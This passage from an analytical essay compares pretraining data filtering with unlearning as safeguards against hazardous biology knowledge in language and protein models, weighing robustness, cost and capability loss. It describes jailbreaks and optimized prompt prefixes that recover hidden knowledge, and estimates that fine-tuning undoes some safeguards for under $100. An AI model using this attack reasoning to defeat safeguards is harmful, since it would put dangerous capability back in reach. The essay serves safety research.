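Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean suggests a more thorough remedy, which is to apply unlearning to a model and then train a new one, starting from random weights, on its predictions. Training one model on another's predictions is called distillation. In the experiment, the copy that started from random weights did not acquire the hidden knowledge, because it learned only from the other model's predictions. If the unlearned model's predictions no longer reveal the unwanted knowledge, the new model has little opportunity to learn it.

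Lee and colleagues tried this after gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. Each time, the new model relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

How well the initial unlearning works affects how robust the distilled model is. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. The uncertainty method did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%, and distilling its model gave a more robust result.

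Training from random weights takes a great deal of computing, so the researchers also tested a compromise called UNDO. It starts the new model from a damaged version of the unlearned one:

starting weights = (1 − a) × unlearned weights + a × b × random noise

The larger a is, the more of the old weights the developer destroys and the more distillation it takes to repair the model. Setting a to 0 changes nothing, while setting both a and b to 1 means the new model starts from scratch. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computing. If that ratio held for the 32-billion-weight model that Ettinger and colleagues priced at $2.75 million, UNDO would cost between $1.65 million and $2.2 million.

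This takes less compute than retraining but is not a quick repair. It still has practical advantages over retraining on filtered data. Filtering requires classifying every document in the corpus, while UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The developer can also test the unlearned model before distilling it, but may discover a filter's mistakes only after the new training run. Companies already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If they apply unlearning to the large model first, the smaller one may gain this protection at little extra cost, though the large one remains as vulnerable as before.

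An expensive remedy can still be worth having because the developer pays for it only if the data proves harmful. In the virology example, unlearning cost 5. If distillation prevented 90% of the harm, it could cost up to 50 before leaving the papers out became the better choice, because the developer has only a one-in-five chance of needing it. This assumes that the developer can withdraw the old model.

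Lee and colleagues also report that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but their main results come from small models in which about half the training text belonged to the unwanted subject or language. English and Korean are much easier to separate than virology and medicine. If the unlearned model's predictions about medicine still draw on knowledge of hazardous virology, distillation could pass on some of that knowledge.

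### When users never touch the weights

Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't always require removing information. Users of a closed model can't fine-tune it unless the company offers that service, so knowledge that no prompt can bring out may do no harm. But it is hard for developers to show that no prompt can bring it out. Deeb and Roger point out that people got past RMU with handwritten jailbreaks after it had withstood many automated attacks.

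BLADE gives some reason for optimism. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested it with reworded questions, jailbreak prompts and automatically generated strings of text designed to force an answer. They also tested whether an outsider could tell which texts the model had trained on. BLADE did best or close to best in each test. But the jailbreak test used only two fixed prompts, and the facts were again about TOFU's invented authors, so these results are weak evidence that BLADE would stop a determined person from recovering weapons knowledge learned in pretraining.

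Łucki and colleagues found text that, placed before a question, raised the RMU model's WMDP-Bio score from 29.9% to 53.9%, and the NPO model's from 29.5% to 46.0%. To find this text, they needed access to the weights, which an outside user of a closed model would not have. Still, the result shows that a prompt can bring out hidden knowledge without any change to the weights.

Whether hiding is enough also depends on the kind of data. Shankar and colleagues distinguish between suppressing an answer, weakening the model's internal representation of the knowledge, and truly forgetting it. They consider suppression enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted passages under ordinary conditions. For memorized personal details, they want at least a weaker internal representation, because an attacker can combine targeted questions with other information about the model. For hazardous knowledge,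 they call for true forgetting.

Unlearning can also make a closed model less useful. McKinney and colleagues found that K-FADE and RMU made Zephyr write gibberish in response to some texts that mentioned viruses or hacking. A model that had never trained on the subject would more likely give a fluent wrong answer. On TOFU, for example, a retrained model made up a genre for an invented author, while the K-FADE model kept repeating her name. A virologist with a harmless question may get nothing useful unless the company keeps the original model running for vetted users.

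For a closed model, hiding knowledge without removing it may be acceptable when the possible harm is moderate, because unlearning then has to prevent only part of the harm, as in the virology example. A method that stops casual users might do that. When the possible loss is ten times larger, unlearning has to prevent nearly all of it, and the people most likely to cause such a loss are also the most likely to keep looking for a way around the unlearning.

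## Whether knowledge left out stays out

Leaving data out protects a downloadable model only until someone puts the knowledge back. A little fine-tuning often restores what unlearning seemed to remove. A model that never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge to restore, so an attacker has to teach it the subject. How long the protection lasts depends on how much training that takes and whether the attacker can get the material.

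### The Deep Ignorance models

Much of the case for excluding data relies on the Deep Ignorance models, which O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch to compare filtered and unfiltered data. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and instructional text.

To build the filter, the researchers used a large language model to extract characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers. A simple text search then flagged every training document containing at least two of those terms. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled examples to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary text, judged the flagged documents. Because it processed only those documents, it used less than 1% of the computing that went into training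 the model.

The strong filter, which did not use the classifier, removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the last. A weaker filter was identical in the first stage but used the classifier in the last, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Random guessing on WMDP-Bio should score 25%, but the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. To better test what the models knew, they made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

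The unfiltered model had been trained until it scored 50% on the original test. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, though some safeguards added after training produced even lower scores. The filtered models' scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

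### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

To test whether the omitted knowledge would stay out of the models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the 24,453 documents they had used to build the filter. They went through the documents twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The test is demanding because the documents cover the same subjects as the questions. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

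One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains small adapters to scramble a model's internal response to hazardous text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A company that adapts a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident, though it might with an unlearned model.

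The researchers also tried to make the missing knowledge harder for the models to learn later by teaching them false biology. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors in them, and mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real facts, but the false documents often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology helps a model guess the answers to biology questions.

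O'Brien and colleagues warn that other attacks would probably extract more from their models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the models' apparent resistance to tampering partly reflects how the weights represent the model, and that a model lacking the information may still recover it quickly.

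### Giving the model the missing text

An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that would be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

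Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using hazardous text, even when the text contained the answer. A filtered model with circuit breaking therefore had some protection against both fine-tuning and supplied text. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then also gave it the abstract, none of the defenses they tested worked.

A model with a search tool can find such passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same tool directly, so the model may add little. That is a fair answer when a single abstract contains the whole solution, but a weaker one when someone has to find, understand and combine many papers. Jerry Wei of Anthropic expected models to get better at that kind of research.

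The test doesn't show whether a filtered model could do that. Copying an answer from a paragraph requires little background knowledge, while combining ten papers on an unfamiliar subject may require a lot. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, then less effective, because a very capable model might learn a withheld subject from a few examples found through search.

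### Leaving viruses out of protein models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how hard it is to undo the exclusion of training data in a different kind of model. A protein language model learns from millions of proteins, which are chains of amino acids, much as an ordinary language model learns from text. The developer hides some of the amino acids in each chain and trains the model to predict them. Biologists use these models to predict the effects of mutations or to design new proteins. Developers typically publish the weights of specialized biological models, and some, including the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3, have left viral data out of training as a safeguard.

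The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where most of the team works, published the study in October 2026. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. One filter removed only the viral proteins, or 0.9% of about 50 million sequences. The widest filter also removed any proteins that closely resembled them, bringing the total to 4.8%.

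Exclusion hurt large models more than small ones. One test scored the models by the correlation between their predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for those trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the two improved almost equally. The larger models evidently could not infer most of the missing information from the rest of the training data. But one viral family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three quarters of the damage to the largest model's predictions of hidden viral amino acids. This was also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best.

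The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that they had left out. At every size, the models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts in predicting hidden amino acids. The table gives the computing this took in exaFLOPs, each of which is a billion billion arithmetic operations, and the cost at the researchers' assumed price of $4 per chip-hour:

| Weights | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
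|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

These are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Restoring predictions about mutations cost less, at most about $23 for the largest model. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on other proteins, but at 650 million weights this loss was less than a tenth of what they regained on viral proteins.

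Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data. Their tests also measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. But even if the true costs were ten times higher, an individual could afford them.

### Stronger than unlearning and still cheap to undo

The four fine-tuning attacks in the Deep Ignorance study took about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack would take close to 10 chip-hours and cost $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They conclude that anyone who already had the data could reverse the safeguard in the Deep Ignorance models for less than $100.

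At that price, each step of fine-tuning costs about half a cent. Undoing a safeguard that fails after 100 steps would cost an attacker 50 cents, and undoing one that fails after 10,000 would cost $50. Even $50 would not stop someone determined to misuse the model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly write that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

Restoring a subject takes little training because a filtered model has already learned English, chemistry and a good deal of biology, so the attacker has to add only what is missing. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion that the model had trained on. Researchers usually compare safeguards with one another, and exclusion does very well by that measure. But an attacker compares undoing the exclusion with training a model from nothing, and undoing it takes far less training.

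The $50 estimate may be too low. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as the maximum needed to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant at that point. If so, a full reversal would take longer. Ten times as much fine-tuning would cost $500, which changes the argument very little.

### Getting hold of the data

The price of the computing doesn't include the training data, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest may be the real obstacle. They cite a figure of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, and think that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. At $50,000, the data would cost a thousand times as much as the computing. Truly dangerous documents could be even harder to collect than the fairly harmless ones in WMDP. But O'Brien and colleagues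 add that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

This obstacle is much smaller for some subjects than for others. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding viral sequences out of their estimate because most of the sequences they used are public. The text filtered for a language model also often comes from the open web. If the hazardous documents are still there, an attacker can collect them too, though separating them from everything else takes expertise or a good classifier.

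A developer that filters its data has already done this sorting. The documents it removed are close to ideal for teaching the model the excluded knowledge, so it has to keep them private. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish theirs, as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their data, models and fine-tuning code.

If access to data is the main barrier, governments and database owners can strengthen it in ways that a model developer can't. In the protein study, leaving certain families of viruses out of the training data for models with 650 million weights mainly harmed predictions about those families, and the models did not easily make up for the missing data by using related families. Restricting the data on a few dangerous families might therefore keep a model bad at predicting their proteins, with little effect on its other uses.

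Fine-tuning on permitted data can still restore part of what filtering removed. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its score for predicting mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed ahead.

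### Whether larger models are harder to restore

A cost of $80 is hardly a barrier, but one that grew with the model might be. The dollar cost of restoring the protein models rose with each increase in model size. Researchers disagree about whether it also rises as a share of the original training cost. If it does, exclusion would protect the largest models better than smaller ones.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that larger models needed less fine-tuning, in proportion to their pretraining, to regain knowledge that had been filtered out. The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights without medical text, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. RMU weakened even faster with size, so filtering's lead over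 it grew. At the largest size, undoing document filtering still took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but filtering individual tokens held up much better.

Maiwald and colleagues report that larger protein models need more fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to recover what was excluded. They had expected larger models to need less. Larger models did learn faster at each step, but exclusion had left them further behind, and this outweighed their faster learning. For every million tokens of pretraining, the models with 35 million weights needed fewer than 420 tokens of fine-tuning, and those with 650 million weights needed about 3,000. The evidence for a further rise is weak, since the range for the largest model, 2,500 to 4,200 tokens, includes 3,000.

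Some of the disagreement comes from how the two teams trained their models. The medical study gave larger models more pretraining text, as language model developers usually do, while every protein model trained on the same amount of data. From the 150-million-weight protein model to the 3-billion-weight one, a twentyfold increase, the number of tokens needed to restore the model rose two- to fivefold. If the pretraining data had also grown twentyfold, the tokens needed would have fallen as a share of that data. This correction is rough, because the protein models also lost more from exclusion the longer they trained, so more pretraining might have raised the number of tokens needed.

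*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) supports the view that the share falls for language models. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and, like the earlier medical study, measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers made up for it. This took between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens at every model size from 113 million to 1 billion weights. Pretraining text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per weight, so fine-tuning as a share of pretraining fell by more than a factor of ten.

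They also tested a way to make the knowledge harder to restore. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, so that the model became actively worse at predicting them. This raised the cost of recovery considerably:

| Weights | Tokens to undo filtering | Tokens to undo filtering with suppression | Filtering, per million pretraining tokens | With suppression, per million pretraining tokens |
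|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 58 | 173 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 27 | 105 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 12 | 152 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 5 | 101 |

At the largest size, suppression made recovery about 20 times as expensive as filtering alone. It also kept the cost of recovery from collapsing as a share of the cost of pretraining, though that share did not clearly rise. Recovery still took only 2 million tokens, and fine-tuning a model of this size on them would cost a few cents at the prices that Maiwald and colleagues use.

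These counts are far below the 305 million tokens that the Deep Ignorance models resisted, partly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting once a filtered model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that learned medicine mostly from web pages. A model can reach that point partly by picking up the style of medical papers, without learning all the medicine it missed. Their results suggest this, because the largest suppressed models had passed that point and still answered medical questions worse than models with filtering alone did after the same attack.

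The relearning tests by Roland and colleagues can't settle the disagreement, because they used the same small amount of text at every size. The cost of recovery depends heavily on the answer. For the 32-billion-weight model that Ettinger and colleagues priced at $2.75 million, recovery would cost about $8,000 if it took 3,000 tokens per million, as in the larger protein models, and about $14 if it took 5 per million, as in the largest medical model with filtering alone. Either share could be different at that size or for another subject. But even the higher figure is small next to what the data might cost, so a favorable trend would protect mainly against people with little money.

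### When the owner wants the knowledge back

When a model can easily regain excluded knowledge, exclusion is a weaker defense, but a developer can more easily reverse an exclusion it regrets. The protein study provides good evidence that such a reversal can work. Maiwald and colleagues restored the largest filtered model's knowledge of viruses, then trained it and the unfiltered model further on laboratory measurements. The two ended within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins and within 0.005 on the rest, so learning about viruses late put the filtered model at almost no disadvantage.

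The evidence for language models is weaker. If the Deep Ignorance models still resisted relearning the filtered knowledge after 10,000 training steps, their owner would also need more than 10,000 steps to restore it fully. The owner could train for longer and mix in general text to protect the models' other abilities, but the study did not test how close this would bring them to the unfiltered model.

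According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a developer could train the withheld content back in fairly efficiently, while an outsider would find it quite expensive. The protein results support the claim about developers better than the claim about outsiders. Fine-tuning takes the same amount of computing per token for both, but the developer has the advantage of already holding the excluded documents, sorted by its own filter.

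In the virology example, waiting was worth 6.4, partly because adding the papers late lost 2 of their benefit of 10. If late training loses nothing, and exclusion prevents a share f of the harm, waiting is worth:

8 − 16(1 − f)

If f is above 0.75, this is better than including the papers at once, which is worth 4. When late training lost 2, f had to be above 0.85. A developer can therefore accept an exclusion that prevents less of the harm if it is easy to correct.

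For an open-weight model, the same ease of recovery also lowers f. If people who restore the knowledge would cause half of the harm anyway, f is 0.5 and waiting is worth nothing, so the developer should include the papers. But if the possible loss is 800, including the papers is worth 20 − 160 = −140, and waiting is better as long as f is above 0.075. Even a filter that stops only attackers who lack the data or the skill would then be worth having. With f at 0.5, however, the expected harm is still 80, so the filter alone does not make the weights safe to publish.

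The owner of a closed model can restore the knowledge just as easily. It faces less risk from outsiders because it can check any data they submit for fine-tuning and screen the conversations in which they supply documents.

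## What exclusion costs in capability

A safeguard that an attacker can undo for $100 may still be worth having if it has almost no drawbacks for the developer. But filters remove harmless text by mistake, along with useful knowledge that appears on the same pages as hazardous knowledge, and they take computing power to run.

### A billion documents

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents, and one million of them (0.1%) are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

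| | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Removed | 950,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Left in | 50,000 | 989,010,000 |

The filter discards more than ten harmless documents for each hazardous one. Its precision is the share of removed documents that really are hazardous:

precision = (r × h) ÷ (r × h + f × (1 − h))

Here r is the recall, f is the false-alarm rate and h is the hazardous share of the corpus. Precision is 8.7% because hazardous documents are so rare that, even with a low false-alarm rate, most of the documents the filter flags are harmless. To reach 50% precision, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand harmless documents.

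A filter that wrongly removes 10 million of a billion harmless documents discards only 1% of them. If these errors were random, the model would lose little, since most facts appear in many other documents. But a filter mostly makes mistakes on documents that resemble the hazardous ones. If 20 million of the billion documents were about biology and all the mistakes fell on those, the model would lose half of its harmless biology documents.

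The keyword filter used by O'Brien and colleagues could flag ordinary biology along with worrying documents. Its list had 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "viral evolution", and any document containing at least two of them was flagged for possible removal. The researchers kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labeled biology texts were in worrying documents, so up to 60% could be in ordinary biology. On a test set that included general web pages, the list caught 98% of the worrying documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were worrying.

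Even that figure overstates the list's precision on training data, because the published scores imply that more than a third of the test documents were hazardous. The list flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training corpus, or about 34.5 million. If only 0.1% of that corpus were hazardous, as in the example, fewer than one in eighty of the flagged documents would be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, but they write that they were surprised by how little general knowledge their models lost, with only slight losses on MMLU from the stronger filter.

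### Losses in neighboring subjects

An average over many subjects can hide a large loss in a few. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, it was worse than an unfiltered model at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It was better at predicting articles on culture, geography and history, which made up more of its training because the researchers kept the total number of training steps the same.

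Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed hazardous biology knowledge from finished models. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU, but they accounted for 57–75% of the fall in the score. For Qwen3.5, whose overall score fell by 5.2 points, this implies a loss of roughly 20 to 26 points in those ten subjects, which a medical student would notice but a programmer hardly would.

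In protein models, it is easier to remove one kind of knowledge without harming the rest. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving out viral proteins had almost no effect on predictions about other proteins, and the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the method "effective and selective". But its effect varied widely among viruses. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. These averages come from only six and nine sets of measurements, respectively, but they suggest that a filter can deprive HIV researchers of a useful tool while barely weakening predictions about influenza, another virus that worries biosecurity experts.

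### The price of running a filter

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training one model. But the whole filtering run occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours that training one model took. The percentages probably differ because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors, which leaves the specialized chips idle part of the time.

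At $2 per chip-hour, the filtering would cost less than $6,000, and a developer can reuse the filtered corpus for several models. The cost depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. For a model with 32 billion weights, about five times as many, the same filter would take about 4% of the chip time for the same text.

Finding a good filter costs more than running it, because a developer has to train a model on the filtered text to see what effect the filter had. The computing contract for all of the team's pretraining runs cost $476,000.

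A company with text to spare can easily replace what it removes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when computing power is plentiful and text is limited, a language model can do best with no filtering at all. That finding concerns filters for low-quality text, but it implies that discarded text becomes more valuable as companies run short of text. The paper also cites evidence that repeating a corpus brings diminishing returns after about four passes. The filter in the example removes about 1.1% of the documents, so a developer could make up the loss by repeating one document in ninety. The loss would matter only if the filter were much broader or the developer were already repeating its text several times.

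### Anthropic's experiment

In an August 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that needed the least compute searched for names from a list, and another used simple statistics about pairs of words. A third compared two language models, one of them specialized in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialized model predicted much better than the other did. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model on labeled examples, and gave a much larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written rules to apply.

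They had no labeled documents to test these on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions, and a version without safety training answered questions from WMDP. The researchers then gave every classifier except the search for names an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so the researchers used the small model instead. They also tried a two-step filter that added Sonnet's judgment to the small model's.

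Adding the best classifier made the filter worse. A model trained on data from the two-step filter scored slightly higher on the harmful test than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in written rules and that a model learns to recognize it better from labeled examples.

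Hazardous text is rare, which is another reason to distrust such scores. The filter from the billion-document example would have an F1 score of 0.97 on a test set that is half hazardous, but 0.16 on the corpus itself, where its precision is 8.7%.

The researchers used the small model alone to filter the training text for medium-sized models. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP benchmark from 33.7% to 30.8%.

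The score fell by 2.9 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% relative reduction. Guessing on every question would score 25% on average, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model was 5.8 points above it. The 2.9-point drop is a third of 8.7. If each model guessed only on the questions it couldn't answer and got the rest right, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing and the filtered one about 8%.

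Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and within those margins the relative reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The starting score was also only 12%, so the experiment can't show how much the same filter would lower the score of a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

At the chosen threshold, the filter caused no significant loss in prose, computer code, mathematics, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. When the filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the text the researchers wanted to remove.

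### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that drops whole documents also discards their harmless parts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in early 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep closely related biology. Only about 23% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages contained no medical tokens. A document filter flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, removing them would discard non-medical text amounting to 9% of the corpus.

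The study compared document filtering with two ways of filtering tokens. Masking lets the model see the medical tokens as context but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces each of those tokens with a blank marker, so the model doesn't see them at all.

Labeling tokens is harder than labeling documents, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal numbers into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. It also counted if it activated one and was next to a token already labeled medical, so "insert the" would be removed along with "catheter".

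This method took too much computation to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier was built on language models pretrained on a mixture that was half medical papers. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.81 for a larger general-purpose model. Running it on every token in the corpus would take well under 1% of the computation needed to train a model with 32 billion weights.

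Rathi and Radford used models with 521 million weights and varied how much each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss in medicine, token filtering always harmed performance in biology less than document filtering did.

Rathi and Radford measured the loss in medicine as a compute slowdown, which is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so computing grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-weight model trained with document filtering predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights, and the one trained with token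 removal did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but did not noticeably lower their scores in other sciences or the humanities. Its effect was clearer when the models answered common health questions in their own words. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 grade these answers, and their paper gives the fall in correctness as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

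A model trained without data on a subject may still answer questions about it, but incorrectly. One of the token-filtered models blamed botulism, a kind of food poisoning, on bullying and social media. The document-filtered model said that a person has a cold when the temperature drops below 40°F. Such answers are another drawback of exclusion for users, and the errors might be harder to spot in more fluent models.

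A 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean the knowledge is 7,000 times as hard to put back. Fine-tuning the largest models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after masking, and one and a half times as many after document filtering. RMU at first made the model much worse at predicting medical papers than any filter did, but the model recovered sharply within a few steps of fine-tuning.

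A developer can't save much by filtering only the last part of the corpus. Rathi and Radford found that masking was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start.

### When the labels are wrong

The best token classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford swapped some of its labels at random. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r is the share of labels swapped, the new error rate is:

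error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If labels are 89% accurate, swapping a tenth of them raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference when the error rate was already high.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it misses less. Rathi and Radford found that this worked for models of up to 521 million weights, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. But the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

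In the billion-document example, suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 95% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The filter then catches another 40,000 hazardous documents but discards another 40 million harmless ones, or a thousand for each additional hazardous one caught.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a model learns from the documents a filter misses. The 50,000 hazardous documents left in the corpus would total 50 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, fine-tuning on just 100,000 tokens of medical papers undid the filtering, by their measure. But an attacker fine-tunes on such text all at once, after pretraining, while the missed documents are scattered throughout pretraining and the model partly forgets each one.

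Shilov and colleagues argue that the harmful documents a filter misses become a bigger problem as models grow. They cite work on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a corpus. In that work, the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for missed documents, larger models need more accurate filters. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question, and also ask whether models could piece together dangerous abilities from harmless text.

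Better labels can be inexpensive. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and these filtered almost as well as those trained on token labels. In another test, they trained larger classifiers on poor labels from a very small model. The token classifier became more accurate than the model that had produced its labels, while the document classifier became less accurate.

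### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

A model trained without a subject might not recognize it well enough to refuse questions about it. Earlier researchers had found something similar with toxic text. Rathi and Radford tested for this problem in medicine by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused other questions. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

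Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is easy. This would also explain their finding that a simple classifier, using the internal numbers of small filtered models, could separate medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but probably not to refuse questions about pathogens while answering questions about strokes.

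### Tests that expert work would fail

These studies measured losses in models that had little expert ability to begin with. The unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored about 46% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while Qwen3.5 scored 82% before Jin and colleagues altered it. Removing advanced virology text from a weak model's training data can leave its score unchanged, because the model would have learned little from that text anyway.

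Two studies, one by Rathi and Radford and one by Maiwald and colleagues, found that larger models lose more of their ability in the removed subject. The researchers describe this as filtering becoming more effective, which is true for a developer trying to keep out an attacker, but it also makes the model less useful to a virologist with a legitimate use for it. Both studies found much smaller effects outside the removed subject, so most users might not be affected.

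Multiple-choice tests can also fail to detect lost knowledge. The strongly filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues still scored 49% on the 405 WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer from the options alone, compared with 35% on the rest. If the options in tests of useful knowledge contain similar clues, a model could lose some of that knowledge and keep most of its score.

Scientific work also consists of many steps that depend on one another. As an invented example, suppose a model plans an experiment in 20 steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets the whole plan right 82% of the time. If filtering lowers its accuracy on each step to 97%, it gets the whole plan right only 54% of the time. A test of separate facts would show a fall of two percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A capable model can often notice and correct its own mistakes, but none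 of these studies tested work of this kind.

The published experiments therefore can't settle whether broad filters would make Anthropic's models much less useful to scientists, as Jerry Wei expects.

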